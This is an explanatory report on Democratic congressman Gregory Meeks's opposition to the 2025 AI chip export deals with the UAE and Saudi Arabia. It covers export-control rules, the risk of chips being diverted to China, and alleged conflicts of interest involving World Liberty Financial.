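# Gregory Meeks's Opposition to the 2025 AI Chip Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

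## The chip deals and the export rules they replaced

Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman from New York, is the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips and announced deals to supply such chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Meeks and other Democrats on the committee opposed the deals because the chips might end up serving China, because the president's family had business with Emirati investors, and because Congress had no vote.

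House rules give the Foreign Affairs Committee responsibility for export controls. The Commerce Department runs the controls day to day, but deciding which countries may buy a sensitive technology is a matter of foreign policy as well as trade. In the Senate, the Banking Committee has the same responsibility, and its senior Democrat is Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts.

### Why AI chips need a license

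The Commerce Department gets its power over these sales from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. According to a 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the law lets the department keep a list of controlled items and require a license to export them. Each license permits a particular export to a particular recipient. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants or refuses the licenses. The chips are processors, mostly Nvidia's, that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models.

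The Biden administration first aimed its AI chip controls at China. In 2023 it extended the license requirement to several other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials feared that Chinese institutions were reaching the chips through foreign cloud services and shell companies, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025). Case-by-case licensing was slow. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, negotiated for months before it could buy Nvidia chips.

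The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, would have replaced much of that bargaining with standing quotas. Eighteen close allies could buy almost without limit, while adversaries such as China remained barred. Nearly everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle tier where each country had a ceiling. BIS set the ceiling in computing power instead of chips, measured as total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), put the ceiling at 790 million units for 2025 through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated that with roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS would presume approval for applications below the ceiling and deny those above it. A government that gave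 Washington the right assurances could have its ceiling doubled.

The Gulf states could also have obtained chips outside the national ceiling. A local company such as G42 could apply to become a "validated end user", with an allocation that did not count against its country's. That allocation was set to rise from 633 million units in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000 at Rhodium's conversion rate. To qualify, the company had to meet security requirements, and its government needed an arrangement with the United States. American cloud companies could get a similar status, which would have let each place up to 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

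Companies were to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) says the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised a regulation to formalize the withdrawal and, later, a replacement rule.

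A year later, Commerce had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Warren had asked for the decision in November 2025. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it. Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review in February 2026, but it disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

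The withdrawal removed the quotas and the separate allocations for approved companies, but it left the 2023 license requirement in place for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Any chip sale the president announced in the Gulf that week therefore still needed Commerce's approval, as a department official confirmed in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

### The deals of May 2025

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week. The Saudi chip deals centered on Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips for a 500-megawatt data center Humain was building. Its rival AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Qualcomm signed a memorandum of understanding. Amazon and Humain said they would put more than $5 billion into an "AI zone" in the kingdom. These were company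 announcements, and Axios reported a chip count only for Nvidia's.

In Abu Dhabi on May 15, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus with five gigawatts of data center capacity, including one gigawatt in the first phase. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department said the computing power was reserved for the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners and said that 200 megawatts were planned for 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

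Commerce did not say how many chips the campus would get. The figure associated with the deal came from press reports citing unnamed sources. On May 13 Bloomberg reported, in a story that also ran as Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), that the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. A day later, Freifeld reported in Reuters's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, citing two sources, that a preliminary agreement would allow 500,000 chips a year at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030. A fifth of them, 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest for their own data centers in the UAE. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.

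According to both reports, the terms could still change. One of Freifeld's sources said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. It was also unclear what the number covered, because the two governments had not yet agreed on what counted as an advanced chip. They planned to leave that definition and the security requirements to a working group. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* observed that the administration had yet to disclose, "or perhaps even determine", crucial terms.

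How far the reported deal exceeded the Biden limits depends on which limit is used. Bloomberg estimated that G42 alone could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the agreement. That is 20 to 30 times the basic national ceiling of 50,000, but only three to five times what G42 could have installed by 2027 as a validated end user. Freifeld put G42's share at three or four times the computing power the Biden rules would have allowed the UAE, which suggests a comparison with the larger of those limits.

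### What Commerce licensed

The first known licenses under the UAE agreement came in October 2025. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg News, reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for export to the UAE. The approvals followed an Emirati commitment to invest a matching sum in the United States. The number of chips was not public.

On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to both G42 and Humain, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the Blackwell generation that succeeded the H100's. That was about a third of the yearly share reported for G42 in May and nearly double the 18,000 chips Nvidia had announced for Humain. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements",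 according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about those requirements at the time of the statement, which does not mention any deliveries.

In July 2026 the administration went further and dropped the license requirement for a list of recipients in the UAE. American export rules sort countries into lettered groups, and the UAE had been in two that limit exports because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4). A rule that took effect on July 10 moved it from both groups to Country Group A:5, which includes Japan and South Korea, as Hawkins noted in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (2026). BIS published the rule in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) and justified it by citing the UAE's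 military partnership with the United States, particularly against Iran, and Emirati commitments to protect sensitive technology.

For AI chips, the change of group alone would have opened the whole country. Since May 2025 BIS had been enforcing the license requirement only for certain D groups, and the UAE was now leaving the one that mattered, D:4. BIS therefore wrote a provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE in general and then exempts these recipients:

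- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share the exemption.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. BIS did not define the phrase.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

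Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also said it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The separate bans on particular end uses and end users, such as military users in China, still apply to exports to listed recipients.

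The list sets no limit on the number of chips, and Commerce no longer has to approve each sale to the companies on it. License approvals are therefore no longer a guide to how much computing power G42 or the American cloud companies bring into the UAE. The rule did not give Saudi Arabia comparable treatment, so Humain still needed licenses.

| Recipient | Announced in May 2025 | Reported in May 2025 | Licensed | Shipped |
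|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE as a whole | Five-gigawatt campus, no chip number | 500,000 chips a year, at least through 2027 | Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars (reported October 2025) | No official count |
| G42 | Builder of the campus, no chip number | 100,000 of those chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents (November 2025); no license needed from July 10, 2026 | No official count |
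| Humain | 18,000 Nvidia chips, plus AMD and Qualcomm agreements | No separate figure | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents (November 2025) | No official count |

According to press reports, the figure of 500,000 chips was a yearly ceiling in an agreement still under negotiation in May 2025, and BIS issued no known license under it until the autumn. In late June, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, still referred to a "reported export cap of 500,000 advanced chips per year" in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). He also warned that a fixed number of chips would provide more computing power with each new generation. Letters from congressional Democrats have since referred to 500,000 chips that the administration approved in May 2025, which makes the deal sound more settled than it was at the time.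 Their wording also makes the deal sound smaller, since a ceiling of 500,000 a year would have allowed up to 1.5 million chips from 2025 through 2027.

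## The national-security objection

Meeks appears to have published nothing about the chip deals between May and November 2025. His clearest statement on them that year is in a letter he and Senator Warren sent to Under Secretary Kessler on December 22. Going by the extracts in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), the letter is mainly about China. The administration planned to let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the H200, which is older than the Blackwell chips going to the Gulf but still powerful. Meeks and Warren asked for the records behind that decision and argued that it contradicted the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential.

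The two lawmakers wrote that the H200 decision was part of "a deeply concerning pattern" and pointed to the licenses Kessler had approved a month earlier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They said the licenses covered tens of thousands of chips worth about $1 billion, and objected to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China. The passage does not name G42 or Humain, or explain how chips in either country would serve China. Meeks made that argument more fully in 2026, in two letters with Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles export controls.

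In the week of the chip deals, Meeks was fighting the administration over arms sales to the UAE. He had placed a hold on arms sales to countries fueling the war in Sudan, where he accused the Emiratis of arming a militia that was committing genocide. The administration went ahead with more than $1 billion in sales anyway. On May 15, the day Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Meeks and Sara Jacobs of California announced joint resolutions of disapproval, which Congress can use to try to block such sales. Their announcement, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks, Jacobs Introduce Joint Resolutions* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025), does not mention chips. When Jacobs questioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio six days later, the subjects were arms and the Trump family's business in the Emirates, according to a transcript from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025).

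On July 28, Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. Their complaint concerned the H20, a different Nvidia chip. *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025) does not mention the Gulf, although the same complaint would also have applied to the UAE deal, which combined chip licenses with Emirati investment.

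| Date in 2025 | Signers | Position on the Gulf chip deals |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Krishnamoorthi | The chips could fall into China's hands |
| May 15 | Meeks, Jacobs | None; opposes arms sales to the UAE |
| May 16 | Senators Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed and Kelly; Representatives Himes and Krishnamoorthi | No credible security assurances; AI data centers would move abroad |
| May 19 | Senators Warren, Schumer, Slotkin, Coons, Reed, Warner, Gillibrand and Van Hollen | Asks the administration to reconsider |
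| July 28 | Meeks, Krishnamoorthi | None; opposes trading away chip controls in talks with China |
| November 20 | Krishnamoorthi | Calls the November licenses a mistake and demands a briefing |
| December 22 | Meeks, Warren | The November licenses belong to a "deeply concerning pattern" |

### The Democratic case in May 2025

Krishnamoorthi was the first House Democrat known to object. He did so on May 13, the day the administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported. Meeks did not sign either of the two longer texts that followed, which set out most of the Democratic case.

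*Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), the joint statement of May 16, singled out G42 for its history of cooperation with China. It also argued that American companies would otherwise have built every one of their Gulf data centers at home. The letter of May 19 (Senate Democrats, 2025) came only from senators, who added that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had partnered with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, held exercises with China's military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They also warned that American start-ups would have to wait longer for scarce chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell processors were already on back order until the end of the year.

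### How chips in the Gulf could serve China

The objection is strongest when based on G42, which was to receive its own chips as well as host American companies. The letter Meeks signed on February 12, 2026, says US intelligence agencies had worried that chips sold to G42 could be diverted for Chinese military or intelligence use (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal reported more specific evidence that July. According to its report, which Warren quoted in an August 5 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the United States had learned from intercepted communications that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms.

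Such an intercept is evidence of what China wanted. It does not establish that G42 was willing to help, but it does mean that G42's good faith would not be enough, because staff, equipment or business contacts left over from earlier dealings with China could give Chinese intelligence access even if management opposed it.

The simplest form of diversion is to ship the chips onward. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, noted allegations that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained smuggled Nvidia components. Warren's letter describes the UAE as a long-standing hub for moving controlled technology to China and to other countries in the Middle East. That history makes chip smuggling through the UAE more plausible, though it concerns controlled goods generally, not AI chips specifically.

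A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data center abroad. It sends its data and code over the network, trains a model there and downloads the result. No chip crosses a border, so a license requirement for shipping chips does not apply. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, made this point to Congress when he introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which the House has passed. In their May 19 letter, the senators warned that China's military could train models this way and use them against American troops. Axios reported when the Gulf deals came out that it was unclear whether they would restrict who could use the chips on site.

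Moving computing power abroad would be a concern even if China never gained access to the chips. Training the most advanced models takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and the Gulf states can offer land and money. If American companies put their largest clusters there, the United States would depend on foreign governments for a technology it now controls. The May 16 statement compared this to American dependence on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025), predicted a "race to the bottom" in which each AI company would feel pressure to move to the Gulf because its competitors had.

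The reported 500,000 chips a year would have been a large share of the supply. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers in 2024, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The Gulf figure is at most a quarter of that, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia's output was growing and its newer chips were more powerful. The licenses known by the end of 2025 covered far fewer chips, which weakens the argument about shortages for that year.

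### The administration's defense

The administration first answered that the UAE had made binding promises. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly told The Hill that the Emiratis had agreed to bring their national security regulations closer to U.S. regulations, with strong protections against diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees". According to The Cipher Brief, the White House also said the UAE would ensure "controlled access to technology", which suggests that the commitments covered the use of the chips as well as their location.

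Kessler gave a more procedural defense at a House subcommittee hearing on June 12, 2025. He said any chips for the Gulf would need approval from BIS, which would consider whether they would be secure once installed. That answer was reasonable at the time, but it stopped being true for G42 in July 2026, when BIS exempted the company from the license requirement.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that smuggling was impractical because a Grace Blackwell system, which combines many chips in one rack, weighs nearly two tons. He also said buyers had a reason to police themselves, because they wanted to keep buying. That incentive is real for a company like G42, whose plans depend on buying American chips for years to come, but it is weaker for a tenant of the data center or an employee acting alone.

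Under the reported terms, American companies would run most of the chips, which would reduce the risk further. An American operator answers to US courts and knows its customers better than BIS could. But this safeguard would not address the loss of computing power to the Gulf, since more American operators there would mean more American infrastructure abroad. The reported requirement that G42 build a matching facility in the United States for each one in the UAE partly addressed that loss.

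The administration argued that Gulf buyers would turn to China if the United States refused them. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, wrote that China surely wished it had made these deals itself. Kessler told the June hearing that the deals would "help cement America's primacy" by spreading the use of American chips around the world. Some outside analysts agreed with the aim. Craig Singleton of FDD told Fox News (2025) that drawing the Gulf states into the American technology ecosystem was a logical way to counter Chinese influence, provided the safeguards were rigorous.

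Democrats had disputed the premise in their May 16 statement, saying that China produced fewer chips than the deals offered and that its chips were worse. Kessler's testimony largely supported them. He said Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei therefore could not have replaced an American supply of 500,000 chips a year in 2025. Kessler cautioned that China was investing heavily and catching up quickly, so the argument applies better to the later years of an agreement that might run to 2030. The Democrats also had not asked for a ban. They wanted exports to go to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and under credible security standards. A smaller deal could have met those terms and still kept Gulf buyers away from Huawei.

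### Republican conditions

Moolenaar, the China committee's Republican chairman, shared many of these worries but supported the deal. In May he wrote on X that such agreements needed "verifiable guardrails" and recalled that his committee had raised concerns about G42 the year before. His June 27 letter to Lutnick, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praises the UAE agreement and recommends terms for it and for similar deals:

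- Advanced chips should report their location to the level of a city or state, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require.
- Chinese entities and nationals should have no physical or remote access to the data centers, which should contain no Chinese chips or equipment.
- American cloud companies should each keep at least 51 percent of their advanced computing capacity in the United States. No single country without a defense treaty with the United States should host more than 10 percent of the world's capacity for training frontier models.
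- Companies should train those models in the United States and keep the finished models under American control.
- Emirati funds should not invest in Chinese AI or semiconductor companies. Moolenaar named a China-focused fund that had belonged to G42 and had since passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm with links to the state.

These terms cover smuggling, remote access and the movement of computing power abroad, so Moolenaar evidently took all three seriously. The letter also suggests that Emirati investors as a whole did not fully leave China when G42 withdrew, because the fund moved to another manager among Abu Dhabi's state-linked firms.

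Some administration officials also questioned the wisdom of putting such a large site in a country where Beijing had significant business ties, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Warren's August 2026 letter cites a Politico report that Commerce Department staff had warned of diversion to China before the department relaxed its controls on the UAE that July.

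### Safeguards and diversion on the public record

The administration has described its safeguards in general terms but has not published the agreements behind them. At the June 2025 hearing, Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler whether the Saudi and Emirati governments had signed anything to prevent diversion or remote access by Chinese entities. Kessler replied that they were "very much aware of the security requirements", which did not answer the question. When Commerce licensed the first chips for G42 and Humain that November, it mentioned strict security and reporting conditions but did not publish their text. In *Krishnamoorthi* (2025), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Krishnamoorthi described the same approvals as coming "without guardrails or meaningful concessions". The published record does not show which description is more accurate.

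After the two governments' working group met in March 2026, the State Department said that the UAE's continued access to chips was accompanied by "demonstrable security compliance". It credited G42 with progress on its "Regulated Technology Environment", the system the company was already using to handle controlled American technology. G42 and its American partners were also considering a "common operating picture" as an additional mechanism, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

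G42 has a compliance system that American officials have looked at, but it is harder to judge whether the system works. On August 19, 2026, fifteen months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote to Lutnick that significant doubts remained about G42's safeguards. They asked for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

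BIS also has few people to check on chips abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and was asking Congress for money to have 30, Axios reported. At a hearing in July 2026, Kessler called the bureau's enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1.

No public evidence shows that AI chips have passed from the UAE or Saudi Arabia to China. Warren's letter of August 5 and the Kamlager-Dove and Meeks letter two weeks later both warn of diversion, but neither cites a case. This supports the administration's position only modestly, because the first known licenses under the UAE agreement date from October 2025, there is no official count of deliveries, and there are few staff to detect diversion. The case on either side is even weaker for Saudi Arabia, because most of the specific allegations concern G42.

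The clearest warning comes from Southeast Asia, where American officials suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia opened its own inquiry in November 2026. Megaspeed also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in the region. The allegations remain unproven, but they undercut Huang's 2025 argument that the systems' weight makes them hard to smuggle, because a two-ton system can easily be sent by freight with false papers.

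### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify their end users, the Associated Press reported. The rule also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

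The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among those five countries, but the duty to identify end users is broader, so a data center in Abu Dhabi that rented chips to a Chinese company would have to say who was using them. The rule addresses part of what the May 2025 statements warned about, and by issuing it the administration accepted that controls on shipments alone had left a gap. It falls short of the ban on Chinese remote access that Moolenaar wanted. It also depends on data center operators knowing who their customers really are, which is difficult when a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary or shell company elsewhere.

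Physical diversion would be the easiest part of the dispute to settle. Commerce could compare the serial numbers of the chips delivered to G42 and Humain with the results of inspections or location reports. If all the chips were where they should be, there would be much less reason to fear smuggling, while a large unexplained gap would confirm the fear. Settling the question of remote access would require an independent audit of customers and their owners, along with records of how much computing each customer used. Neither check would resolve the concern about computing power moving abroad, which could be assessed by comparing the share of American companies' frontier-training capacity located in the Gulf with Moolenaar's 10 percent limit. If Huawei began delivering chips to Gulf buyers in large numbers, the administration's warning about Chinese competition would be more convincing than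 it was in 2025.

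## The conflict-of-interest objection

Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, was already in business with the president's family when the Trump administration negotiated chip sales to the company. He had backed the purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons founded in 2024 with Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. Witkoff is now the special envoy to the Middle East. Meeks and his colleagues suspect that the investment influenced the chip decisions, which the White House and World Liberty deny.

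### The money and the chip decisions

Eric Trump signed the sale on January 16, 2025, four days before his father's inauguration. The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million. Of the first installment of $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). World Liberty confirmed the sale to Fortune, Weiss reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

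The two aides who signed for Sheikh Tahnoon held senior posts at G42. The company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, beside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

Trump's own share was probably larger than the first reports suggested. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, put his income from the stake sale at $263 million. According to a letter that House Oversight Democrats (2026) published, he owned 70 percent of one of the family entities that received the money. The family took about three quarters of the first installment. If it took the same share of the full $500 million and all of it passed through that entity, Trump would have received about $262 million. This is close to Warren's figure, which suggests that Aryam paid the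 second installment too, and that Trump profited from the deal after taking office.

World Liberty also issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that the company promises to exchange for one dollar. On May 1, 2025, the company announced that MGX would use USD1 for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty gained much less than $2 billion from the deal, because Binance received the tokens and could exchange them for dollars. Until Binance did so, World Liberty could earn interest on the dollars behind the tokens. Some accounts, including The New Republic's *The Business Press Is in Denial About Trump’s UAE Bribe*, treat the full $2 billion as a payment to World Liberty.

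Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, cites Bloomberg's calculation that a 4 percent return on those holdings would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. The transaction also raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion.

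| Date | Event | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty | Nothing about the sale |
| May 1, 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's use of USD1 | The $2 billion transaction |
| May 13–15, 2025 | Commerce announces the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule; Trump unveils the Abu Dhabi campus | The plans, with chip numbers from unnamed sources |
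| September 15, 2025 | The New York Times publishes an investigation of the USD1 and chip deals | People with roles in both |
| November 19, 2025 | Commerce authorizes chips for G42 and Humain | The authorizations, but still not the 49 percent stake |
| January 31, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the stake | The buyer, the price and the first payments |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS exempts G42 from the license requirement | The stake and Trump's reported income from it |

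Critics in May 2025 could therefore cite the Binance investment but not the stake. Fortune asked Eric Trump that month whether G42 had backed World Liberty. He would not name the investors and said only that some were "pretty meaningful".

The Times investigation described Witkoff and Sheikh Tahnoon as both diplomatic allies and business partners, and found that a senior executive in the UAE was working for G42 and World Liberty at the same time. World Liberty had announced in May that Witkoff was fully divesting, but according to a summary in Business Standard (2025), he still had a financial interest in August. Common Dreams reported that the Times interviewed more than 75 people. The investigation found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, according to the text reposted as World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn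 Crypto Investment*.

No statement by Meeks from 2025 connecting World Liberty with the chips has come to light.

### Letters and hearings in 2026

Meeks first wrote about World Liberty on January 8, 2026, three weeks before the stake became public. With Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the committee's vice ranking member, and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrat on the Oversight Committee, he asked the acting inspectors general of the Commerce and State departments to investigate Witkoff. The three lawmakers pointed out that Witkoff had said in March 2025 that he was transferring his holdings to his sons, but in August he still reported an interest. The extracts in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Amo, Garcia Demand Investigation* (2026), from Meeks's office, concern Witkoff's negotiations with countries that had growing ties to his family's company. They do not mention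 chips.

Four days after the Journal's report, Meeks confronted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a House Financial Services Committee hearing. World Liberty had applied for a national bank charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. Meeks argued that a foreign investment in the president's family company became a national security concern once the president was conducting foreign policy with the investor's country. He asked Bessent to halt the application and investigate.

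Bessent did not agree to do so. He accused Meeks of lobbying for a donor on a 2006 trip to Venezuela, and Meeks shouted at him to "stop covering up for this president", according to theGrio. The exchange yielded no new information about the chips.

Meeks and 40 Democratic colleagues followed up with a letter to Bessent, which Meeks's office announced on February 19 in *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family’s $500 Million Deal* (2026). They asked how the government kept foreign officials from gaining leverage through bank charters and what role the White House and the Treasury played in charter decisions, and they requested answers within a week. That summer the OCC gave World Liberty's trust company preliminary approval. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026), citing the Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors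 also held 49 percent of the new bank's holding company.

The chip decisions themselves were the subject of a letter to Commerce's acting inspector general, dated February 11. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks signed it with 13 other House Democrats, including the senior Democrats on the Intelligence, Oversight and Armed Services committees. They asked him to establish:

- whether Sheikh Tahnoon's stake influenced the decision to start approving chip licenses
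- whether that decision came from the White House or from Commerce
- whether BIS first assessed the effects on national security and foreign policy, and shared its assessments with other agencies and Congress
- whether officials consulted career experts at Commerce and in the intelligence director's office
- whether any official or agency objected, and why
- whether Kessler had set a clear licensing policy for the UAE, based on risk assessments, before issuing licenses
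- who initiated, reviewed and approved the licenses
- whether BIS followed its normal procedure, with timely review by the State, Defense and Energy departments and final decisions by career staff

Only one of these questions is about the stake. The rest are about procedure, and an inspector general could check much of that in Commerce's files without proving anyone's motives. But if the decision came from the White House, the inspector general might not have access to the most important records.

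Kessler appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, four days after BIS exempted G42 from the license requirement. The hearing was officially about his bureau's budget (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Kamlager-Dove asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick. The Russian state outlet RT reported in *US lawmakers question Trump’s UAE AI chip policy change* (2026) that Bill Keating of Massachusetts asked whether Kessler had discussed the restrictions with Witkoff, and that Kessler declined to comment. Kessler's denial counts against the simplest version of the allegation, in which the company or the family lobbied him directly, but Lutnick or the White House could still have instructed him.

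On August 19, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks put the unanswered question to Lutnick himself in a letter published by Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). They also asked whether Trump or White House staff had requested the UAE's new export status, and whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had approved it. They asked for the records of the review, the changes in Emirati conduct that justified the decision, and any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. They set a deadline of September 2.

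As of early December 2026, no reply from Lutnick had become public, and there was no public sign that the inspectors general had opened an inquiry. They may still have opened one, since inspectors general often work for months before announcing anything.

Democrats later turned to other financial ties. On November 17, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove joined Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, in a letter to Lutnick's son Brandon, who chairs the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald (House Judiciary Democrats 2026). The firm reportedly held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares, worth over $1.3 billion, when Lutnick transferred his ownership of the firm to trusts for his adult children. The letter concerns press reports that Lutnick had prevented restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. It is not about the UAE, although Nvidia also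 stood to profit from the Gulf sales.

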